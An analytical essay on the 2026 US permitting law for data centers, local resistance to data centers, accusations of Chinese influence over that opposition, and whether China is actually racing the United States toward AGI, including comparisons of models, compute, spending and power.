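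The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, another Democratic sponsor, estimated that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. It cited the consultancy Grid Strategies. The estimate comes from a politician promoting the bill, and it depends on how many data centers companies build and how strictly FERC writes the rules. It is also only about a tenth of the projected cost of the Ohio campus described earlier, so the charge may protect households without discouraging many developers.

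Utilities will have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, which should help regulators check who is causing costs. A new Data Center Community Assistance Program will offer technical advice to local governments, Blum (2026) reported in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. A rural county board could use this advice to judge a developer's claims about noise or water. FERC takes on new work while it is still deciding on the grid operators' proposals from November, and McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the agency's main problem is setting priorities.

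### The votes and the coalition

Two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, introduced the bill with Heinrich and Whitehouse on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds voted no. On December 1 the House passed it 249–176, with 46 Democrats in favor and most of their party against.

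Democratic votes were decisive in both chambers. If the 15 Senate Democrats who voted for the bill had voted against it, it would have failed 47–48. If the 46 House Democrats who supported it had done the same, it would have failed there 203–222.

The coalition included business groups, labor unions, power producers and renewable energy companies. The American Clean Power Association welcomed the law because faster permits for transmission lines help wind and solar farms, which often need long lines to reach cities.

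The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice opposed the bill. Scholars of environmental and energy law raised twelve objections in a November letter to senior Senate Democrats, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). They argued that the damage to wetlands and communities would begin at once, while any benefit to the climate would be modest and uncertain. They also complained that the most favorable modeling left out emissions from liquefied gas exports, which it projected to be 8 to 15% higher. Bookbinder agreed with supporters that the bill would improve transmission policy and make renewable projects easier to permit, but objected that it would also make fossil fuel projects even easier to permit.

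Opponents also made data centers central to their campaign. Within hours of the bill's release, they planned to link it to data centers in their public messages, according to a leaked transcript described in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap's polling helps explain this choice, since 71% of Americans said in 2026 that they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center* (Chow, 2026) reported critics' warning that the bill would encourage data centers that run on gas. Some supporters responded that the bill would not help data centers at all, which Heatmap called untrue.

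### What supporters said about China

Supporters mainly cited electricity prices, jobs and the need to build. The table lists the reasons that two Republican officials, three of the bill's sponsors and the White House gave in public statements.

| Speaker | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| Senator Capito, September | Reliable energy, secure jobs, modern infrastructure, economic growth |
| Senator Heinrich, November | Lower electricity bills, payments by data centers, more than 100,000 jobs, lower carbon emissions |
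| Senator Whitehouse | An end to data center "free-loading" |
| Jarrod Agen, White House energy adviser, December | Higher wages, savings, $1.5 trillion of energy investment |
| Energy Secretary Wright, December | Data centers that supply their own power without raising local prices |
| White House, at the signing | Faster permits, lower energy costs, more American jobs |

None of these six statements mentions China. The sample is small, and some members of Congress may well have raised China in the debate. But the speakers include the bill's main negotiators and the officials who promoted it for the president, and they could have used the argument. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) opens with permits, costs and jobs. Its other release on the law, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*,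 puts energy bills in the title.

In July 2025 Wright's department had warned that the country could lose an "AI arms race" if it failed to power data centers. When he argued for the law, after midterm elections in which voters turned against data centers, he promised that communities would not pay more for electricity. He may still have believed in the race, but he evidently did not think it was the best argument for the law.

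The text gives little support to the race claim either. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the replacement text that the sponsors prepared before the Senate vote, has 84 section headings, and none of them mentions China, AI or national security. Neither does its revised statement of NEPA's purposes.

### From emergency orders to ordinary law

A statute passed by ordinary votes can make emergency measures permanent, although it does not suspend the rules. For example, the Patriot Act of 2001 expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Congress set an expiry date for some of the new powers, then made most of those permanent in 2006.

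The permitting law arguably did something similar. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, and the Interior Department used it to cut reviews to a few weeks. Less than two years later, Congress narrowed the reviews and took away the main remedy in court. Bookbinder argues that this binds future governments to the Trump administration's energy permitting policies.

The bill also became law nine weeks after its introduction, which is unusually fast for such a large change. The law scholars noted that it was written without a hearing, a committee vote on amendments or a committee report. The sponsors put their text into H.R. 2347, a House bill about taxes on damages for sexual abuse. Congress often reuses bills in this way, but the lack of hearings gave opponents fewer chances to question the provisions in public.

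The stronger case is that the law came out of ordinary politics. Congress had debated versions of permitting reform for decades. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by a group that supports the law, traces the law to the SPEED Act and the PERMIT Act, which the House had already passed. The two parties also had to bargain, which an emergency order does not require. Republicans got easier permits for pipelines, and Democrats got transmission lines and charges for data centers.

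Congress also departed from some of the emergency measures. None of the section headings refers to the section 202(c) orders that keep coal plants open. The protection for permits restricts the president, and the guarantee of public comment reverses some of what agencies did in 2025. The Senate text also requires public announcements about certain Energy Department nuclear facilities, an area where the administration had relied on exemptions from independent licensing.

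The law fails the text test because its stated purposes do not mention China or national security. It also fails the legal test because Congress needed no emergency to pass it. The law would probably have passed without the claim of a race with China. Data centers made the power shortage more urgent, but rising demand and higher bills were enough to explain that urgency. The race claim may have made the White House more eager to sign, but the Democrats whose votes decided the outcome had other reasons to support the bill.

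The case for permanence is more convincing about oversight than about China. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on data centers, but restoring the old rules on lawsuits would take another act of Congress. If Democrats tried to pass one after taking control in 2027, they would probably need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

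## State and local resistance to the race claim

Congress left most decisions about private land to states, counties and cities, and in 2026 many of them rejected data centers. On November 3, communities in ten states held 41 votes on data center development. Voters chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

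| Question on the ballot | Votes | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban most or only large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Stop development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Introduce zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require voters' consent for certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
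| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Oppose data centers in a non-binding statement | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Support data centers in a non-binding statement | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Clear the way for data centers at particular sites | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Require a review of some developments | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

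Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and nine of the 41 were non-binding. A town is also more likely to hold such a vote if a proposed data center has already angered residents, so the results overstate opposition nationwide.

Polls that include people with no project nearby show a similar trend. Registered voters in Heatmap's polls went from an even split on a nearby data center in August 2025 to the 71% opposition mentioned earlier, with 21% in favor (Masley, 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). A University of Pennsylvania poll in August 2026 found 61% opposed to new data centers in their area, up 12 points since the winter (Axios, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*).

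People who accept the race claim might still want the data centers to go somewhere else, so a question about the whole country is more informative. In an August YouGov poll, 24% of Americans said building new data centers was good for the country, and 47% said it was bad. The question did not mention China, so some of the 47% may believe in the race and still think data centers do more harm than good.

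### How states and localities can refuse

Many local governments have passed moratoriums, which temporarily stop new approvals, often while officials write permanent rules. At least 54 had done so by May 2026, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026).

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers (Brown, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in June (Dalban, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own and announced a one-year pause (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). The pause covers data centers of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*,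 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the size of the hypothetical Virginia campus. Maine's legislature had earlier passed an 18-month freeze on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

States and localities can also make a project less attractive without banning it. State commissions decide how much of the cost of new power plants and lines a data center pays, legislatures can withdraw tax exemptions, and state agencies can reject a site for a gas plant. Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill, elected governors of Virginia and New Jersey in 2025, both campaigned on electricity costs. Spanberger promised to make data centers pay their fair share, and Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs.

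Cities can refuse to supply water to data centers. In 2025 the developer of Project Blue, a data center near Tucson, Arizona, wanted the city to annex its site, which would have given it access to city water. The city council unanimously refused. The developer then continued the project outside the city and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, counts the projects that local opposition blocks or delays. Its report *Q1 2026* lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

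Together, the two quarters total 120 projects and $198 billion, if no project appears in both. These totals combine canceled projects with others that may only be delayed, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or money. The totals are better evidence of widespread opposition than of lost computing capacity. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reported that 833 groups in 49 states were opposing data centers, twice as many as before.

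### What opponents object to

Voters' main concerns in November were energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had fought for years. The ballot measures reflect these concerns. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, a development now needs voters' approval if it uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

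The risks of AI itself are much less prominent in these local fights. Bonatesta describes the measures without mentioning dangerous AI systems. The subject comes up more in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "the existential threat of AI" in April 2026, a month after proposing a national moratorium on new data centers.

A general dislike of AI probably strengthens local opposition. The news site SOFX reported that 46% of registered voters in an NBC News survey viewed AI negatively. Masley, who thinks the backlash is homegrown, points out that data centers combine heavy energy use, billionaires and a polarizing technology, while their users live elsewhere. But a town that bans a data center over electricity bills has not decided that AI development should slow down, and it might accept a cleaner project that paid its own costs.

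### The Stratos project in Utah

Stratos was planned as a data center site roughly twice the size of Manhattan. A local planning council approved it in early May 2026 (Brumfiel (2026), *The theory taking the rich by storm*). Opposition grew, and the president of the state senate, J. Stuart Adams, called for a much smaller footprint (E&E News, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). By early June the developers were scaling back their plans (Eastman (2026), *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash*). The opponents had won concessions after losing the formal vote, though they had not stopped the project.

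Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality who leads the project, blamed China. He told Fox News that his staff had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied the accusation.

An internet address can suggest where a message came from, but not who paid for it. An employee of Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. Brumfiel checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to its revenue over the previous decade. O'Leary did not respond to Brumfiel's requests for comment.

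### Is China behind the opposition?

There is better evidence that people in China have tried to influence the debate. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about data centers raising electricity prices. They posted these on X with links to real news stories.

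OpenAI benefits when people trust data centers, but it did not exaggerate the campaign's success in its report. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning the posts did not spread much beyond the operators' own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and the operation had tried to interfere in it.

In August, X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, according to Axios. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy in a way that X considered potentially manipulative. X has an interest in the question because Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. The count does not measure how many Americans saw or believed the posts.

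The broadest accusations come from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wrote its May 2026 report, according to the news site Domino Theory. He makes three arguments:

- **State media:** Chinese outlets have run stories in English that blame American data centers for higher electricity bills. But American outlets have published countless stories on the same subject, as WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* points out.
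- **A donor in Shanghai:** Neville Roy Singham, an American living in Shanghai, gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Groups in his network oppose data centers and often repeat Chinese government positions. The money also paid for years of work on other subjects, so the total says little about spending on data centers.
- **European donors:** Swiss and British billionaires' foundations fund environmental groups that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium. This is foreign money, but the grants do not show that China directed the campaign.

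Lyman acknowledges that the Justice Department had not charged any group in Singham's network with failing to register as a foreign agent. He also treats the timing of Sanders's moratorium bill, introduced 107 days after the letter, as suspicious. Advocacy groups often ask for a bill before a senator introduces one, so the timing is weak evidence of foreign coordination.

Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the opposition for a year when WIRED asked about it in June. It had found no organized or large campaign that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two partial exceptions. One was a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned US technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages with AI-made images, often run from Bangladesh and possibly just to earn money. Graphika concluded that Americans were leading the conversation.

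Masley reaches a similar conclusion about China's influence in his review. He accepts that some American groups with ties to Singham's network have helped block data centers in one or two places, together with many angry residents. Their involvement is more serious than a few unread posts, but it cannot explain opposition in 49 states or a sharp change in national polls. China has a motive to slow American construction and has apparently tried, but Americans would very probably have opposed these projects anyway.

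### Congress and the police take an interest

On June 4, 2026, three House Republicans, led by Brett Guthrie, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests" such campaigns, Gizmodo reported. Their evidence included Lyman's report and one by Power The Future, an advocacy group that blames national environmental organizations and billionaire donors for the opposition. *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reports that local officials in Guthrie's heavily Republican Kentucky district were pushing back against data centers at the time.

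A later letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office asked the Justice Department to investigate, while acknowledging that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs. Representative Lance Gooden's office (2026) published another letter to the department in July. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (Smith, 2026) reports that House Republicans asked the Treasury and the tax authorities in September to examine nonprofits' funding. The letters from Guthrie, Cotton and Gooden all draw on Lyman's report, so they are not three independent sources of evidence.

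Security agencies have focused more on violence. The Miami Herald reports that WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, where police and intelligence agencies share information. The reports warn of "anti-tech extremism", a new category that Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* links to anger about AI, data centers and job losses.

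Some of the threats against data centers and their supporters are real. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers." A Northern Virginia intelligence center reported that anti-government extremists had done early planning for attacks on data centers and other infrastructure. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other crimes.

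But the agencies are also interested in lawful politics. A New York bureau warned that AI "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest", Tom's Hardware reported. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts against AI data centers. Such monitoring could discourage people from speaking at a zoning hearing even if the police never question them.

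Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have lobbied for a new "critical infrastructure" designation and for companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information on US citizens. There is a reasonable case for sharing information about a specific threat against a building. But unless the rules clearly prevented it, companies and law enforcement could also share the names of people who merely organized a petition.

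### Federal overrides and secret negotiations

The federal government cannot simply order a county to rezone farmland, but Congress could restrict local decisions by law, as it did for cell towers in 1996. Local governments still decide where those towers go, but they must give written reasons for a refusal and may not effectively prohibit service. A similar law for data centers could keep public hearings but make it much harder for local governments to reject a project.

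So far, the federal government has mostly bypassed local governments, as the Bureau of Land Management did near Boulder City, Nevada. In November, the city's voters refused to allow data centers on another piece of land, but their decision does not bind the bureau. The December 2026 permitting law also limits states' power to block federal water permits.

Despite the race claim, Trump has been more cautious about overriding state laws on data centers than those on AI. In his December 2025 order against state AI regulation, he asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many state rules. But he told them it should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

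Developers can limit public scrutiny without help from the federal government. Before revealing its plans, a company may ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep information such as the company's name secret. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this. If landowners in the invented Virginia county knew that a rich technology company wanted 500 acres, they would probably raise their prices.

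When local officials sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, residents may learn about a project only shortly before the hearing. They cannot examine a company's record on noise or water if they don't know which company it is. County officials had signed such an agreement for Project Blue, and people in Tucson learned of Amazon's reported role from a local news outlet. Public-records laws can force some disclosures, but often too late to affect the first vote. A county could protect the developer's bargaining position and still require disclosure of the company's name and the project's water use and power demand well before the hearing.

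### When one audience accepts the claim and another does not

A data center needs different permissions from different government bodies. A president who accepts the race claim can offer federal land, but he cannot decide how a county board votes. The claim can therefore persuade federal officials without getting a particular data center built.

Local voters could judge a data center by its effects on bills, water and land, as ordinary politics usually does with a large building, without deciding whether China was close behind in AI. In Wæver's terms, they kept the issue out of emergency politics. Their votes show that the race claim did not outweigh their objections, but do not show whether they believed it. This result fits the argument that people accept abstract threats more easily than threats that conflict with their own experience, though higher electricity bills could explain it equally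 well.

Officials who face such a refusal can offer better terms, as Energy Secretary Wright did when he promised that communities would not pay more for electricity. They can also move the decision to an audience that is more likely to agree, such as a federal land agency. The accusations about China are another response, and they amount to a second securitizing move because they present opposition to data centers as part of the foreign threat. They are addressed to prosecutors, tax officials and the police, who can act without winning a local vote.

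This second move has persuaded some members of Congress to ask for investigations, but it evidently did not persuade many of the voters it concerned. Five months after Guthrie's letter, those voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 votes.

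## Is China racing, and how close is it?

The national-security case for faster approvals depends on China both trying to win a decisive contest and being close enough to win it. These two claims need separate evidence, because China could be close behind without wanting to build superintelligence, or could want to build it but lack the chips.

### What the Chinese government is pursuing

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The goal is competitive, but a country could lead by using AI in the most factories or by building the most capable model.

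China's current AI policy is mostly about putting AI to use. The main national program, AI+, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, education, health care and other sectors. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces the program to the government's 2024 work report, published before Trump's second term began. The AI+ plan mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and help with China's demographic problems. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whereas a government that expected one country to win outright would more naturally compare it to the atomic bomb.

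The 140-page five-year plan that China's legislature passed in March 2026 mentions AGI in less than half a sentence, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". No earlier national policy document of comparable importance had named AGI, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. The plan may not mean AGI in the American sense, because the Chinese term also means "general-purpose AI". A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes from the brief, careful wording that officials are still more interested in near-term uses.

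Officials are much more emphatic about self-sufficiency in chips and other technology. The five-year plan has a full section on self-reliance and calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers and urged the industry to make Chinese hardware and software "easy to use" instead of merely "usable", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

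When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese officials limited imports to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The limits kept advanced chips from Chinese companies, so they are better evidence of the government's priorities than a speech. A government that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible would probably have let its companies buy every H200 they could get. But officials planning for a long contest might also limit imports, since Washington could cut off the supply again.

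Military aims are harder to judge because armed forces keep much of their work secret. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*, a December 2026 ChinaTechNews commentary, Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips. The commentary's total does not separate out the military's share, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that his company broke no trade laws. China very probably wants military AI, as the United States does, but it would want this whether or not it was racing to superintelligence.

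### Is the superintelligence race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, doubts that China and the United States are racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He concludes that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung.

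A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the claim that Chinese officials do not describe AI as a race, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Many of the people who promote the idea of a race with China also gain from it through investment, contracts or lighter regulation.

An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described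 an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is an overstatement, since supporters of the December 2026 permitting law mostly argued for it without mentioning China.

The examples show why companies would exaggerate, but a company can also profit from a true warning, so the argument depends more on what people in China are doing. The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh on that point comes from Chinese companies. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also talks about AGI.

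In 2026 Chinese developers also became more open about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. A small lead in the race could grow quickly if each model sped up work on the next. In June Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American work on it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). By November Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the technique "a very plain idea", according to a November survey of the Chinese debate by jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet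 superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies have small budgets for their ambitions. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer treats this as a sign that AGI is a lower priority in China. This is weak evidence, because a company with less money and fewer chips would spend less even if it wanted AGI just as much. Some prominent Chinese scientists do favor a different route to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

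The Communist Party has also begun to discuss the subject. In mid-November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it, which could endanger humanity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks in an outlet that authoritative. The article did not call for slowing down. It suggests that Americans are not alone in taking superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show that China is trying to build it first.

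So Ó hÉigeartaigh is largely right about the Chinese government's public policy, but less so about Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues, who worry about a race, also find that China is not obviously acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret program is possible, but it would need a great many advanced chips, and Transformer reports no concerted state effort to pool the country's computing power for one.

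His argument does not apply to a more modest version of the race claim. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese, whereas many Biden officials feared that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. China is competing in the contest Sacks describes. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the country's five-year plan seeks global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But a contest for customers has no obvious end, so it gives a government less reason to skip a hearing.

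### How far behind is China?

Chinese models are fairly close to the American frontier. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers built seven of the 28 most capable language models in a March 2026 ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Brookings found that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks that a model carries out by itself. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so this comparison is dated.

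oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian study from July 2026, describes a consistent pattern in which open models catch up with the frontier within months. In May, Anthropic warned that Chinese developers could narrow the gap to only a few months by exploiting loopholes in US chip controls, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The warning implies that Anthropic thought the gap was then somewhat larger. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls, which gives it a reason to stress how fast China could catch up.

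The gap in computing power is much larger. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). China and all other countries shared the rest, so the United States had at least three times as much as China. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total.

The figure counts computers by location, so it understates what Chinese companies can use if they rent computing power abroad, one of the loopholes Anthropic named. It would also miss smuggled chips that nobody has reported.

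Estimates of American spending in 2026 range from $650 billion to $760 billion, depending on when they were made and which companies they include. The best-known Chinese figure is a draft state plan worth about $59 billion a year. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese one leaves out spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centers cost less to build in China.

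| Measure | United States | China | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top language models | At most 21 of 28 | 7 of 28 | Models in a March 2026 ranking (Caixin) |
| Nvidia chips on sale | Blackwell | H200, about a generation older | US sales rules in June 2026, before any H200 shipments to China had begun (Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*) |
| Advanced AI computing | About 75% of the world total | At most 25% | Location of the computers in 2025 (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) |
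| Spending | $725 billion in 2026 | About $59 billion a year | Plans of leading US companies, and a draft Chinese state plan without private spending (Bloomberg) |
| New power capacity | 51 gigawatts | 429 gigawatts | Power plants of all kinds added in 2024, for all users (OpenAI, October 2025) |

Data center capacity is the hardest of these to compare. American developers usually describe a site by the electricity it can draw, while Chinese planners have set targets in calculations per second. An earlier national plan, which CSET translated, aimed for more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) by 2025, with 35% for AI. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing which chips each site uses and how precise the calculations are, since the same chip can do many more calculations per second at lower precision.

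### Why the measures disagree

Defenders of the race claim can cite electricity, where China is far ahead, and skeptics can cite computing, where it is far behind. Both can be right because AI needs both electricity and chips. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that rate, a gigawatt of spare power could run nearly half a million of them. China added 429 gigawatts in one year, but it cannot legally buy those chips.

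Plentiful electricity helps China make up for weaker chips. If a Chinese chip did half as much work on the same power, a data center there could install twice as many and pay a larger electricity bill. This works only if Chinese factories can make enough chips. The power figures also overstate China's advantage for AI, because most of the new electricity goes to homes, factories and vehicles, and much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which don't run at full output all day.

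The gap in models is smaller than the gap in computing partly because Chinese developers have learned to use computing more efficiently. Many of their models activate only the parts needed for each piece of text. Some also store numbers in a shorter, less precise form, which can halve the memory a model needs with little loss of quality.

Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than discovering everything from scratch. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale against its wishes, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation for China's progress, because Chinese developers' technical reports describe real innovations.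 To the extent that distillation matters, China's position in the rankings depends on American progress and would be hard to turn into a lead.

Rankings also measure how well a model answers, not how many people a country can serve with it. A developer with limited computing power may build an excellent model but be unable to run millions of copies of it. This limit would matter more if AI took over a large share of office work or AI research.

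*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that comparing only chips, cloud services and models is too narrow. In its view, China is quietly building a position further down the supply chain, in the energy and materials that the industry depends on. If so, the United States could lead on most of the measures in the table and still rely on China for parts of its data centers.

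### China's national computing network

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile would operate most of them, and at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described an early draft that could still change. With related power grid work, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan (about $740 billion), roughly what the leading American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

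Chinese officials had given a figure similar to Bloomberg's in January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure. The officials projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, according to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the officials projected the total investment that the build-out would bring about, whereas Bloomberg's sources excluded private companies. Either way, China had projected investment on this scale six months before the White House published its AI Action Plan.

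The network also has a fairly ordinary purpose. Officials want computing power to become a public utility that people can use as easily as they switch on a light, according to *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. They plan to link scattered data centers by 2028 so that a hospital or factory in one province can rent spare capacity in another. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) expected the economy as a whole to benefit most.

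A network like this is poorly suited to training a frontier model. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together. Scattered data centers are better for running finished models, because each request can go to a different site. The government could still reserve its largest sites for one developer, and starting to do so would be a warning sign.

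### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese developers are gaining users in the United States without building anything there, because most of their leading models are open-weight. Anyone can download the trained model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, whereas the best American models are usually available only as a paid service. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Brookings. Airbnb's customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "very good" and "fast and cheap". A growing number of Silicon Valley startups prefer to build on Chinese models.

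This supports the part of the race claim about standards and influence. Developers who build products on Qwen learn its tools and may stay with it, and Chinese companies can then sell them support and other services. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model a hundred times and never put it into a product.

More data centers in Virginia would not solve this problem for American developers. An American company can run a Chinese model such as Qwen in an American data center, so building data centers faster could even make Chinese models cheaper to use. As a more direct response, Brookings suggests that the government offer grants or subsidized computing power to Americans who develop strong open models.

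### How a race claim can make itself true

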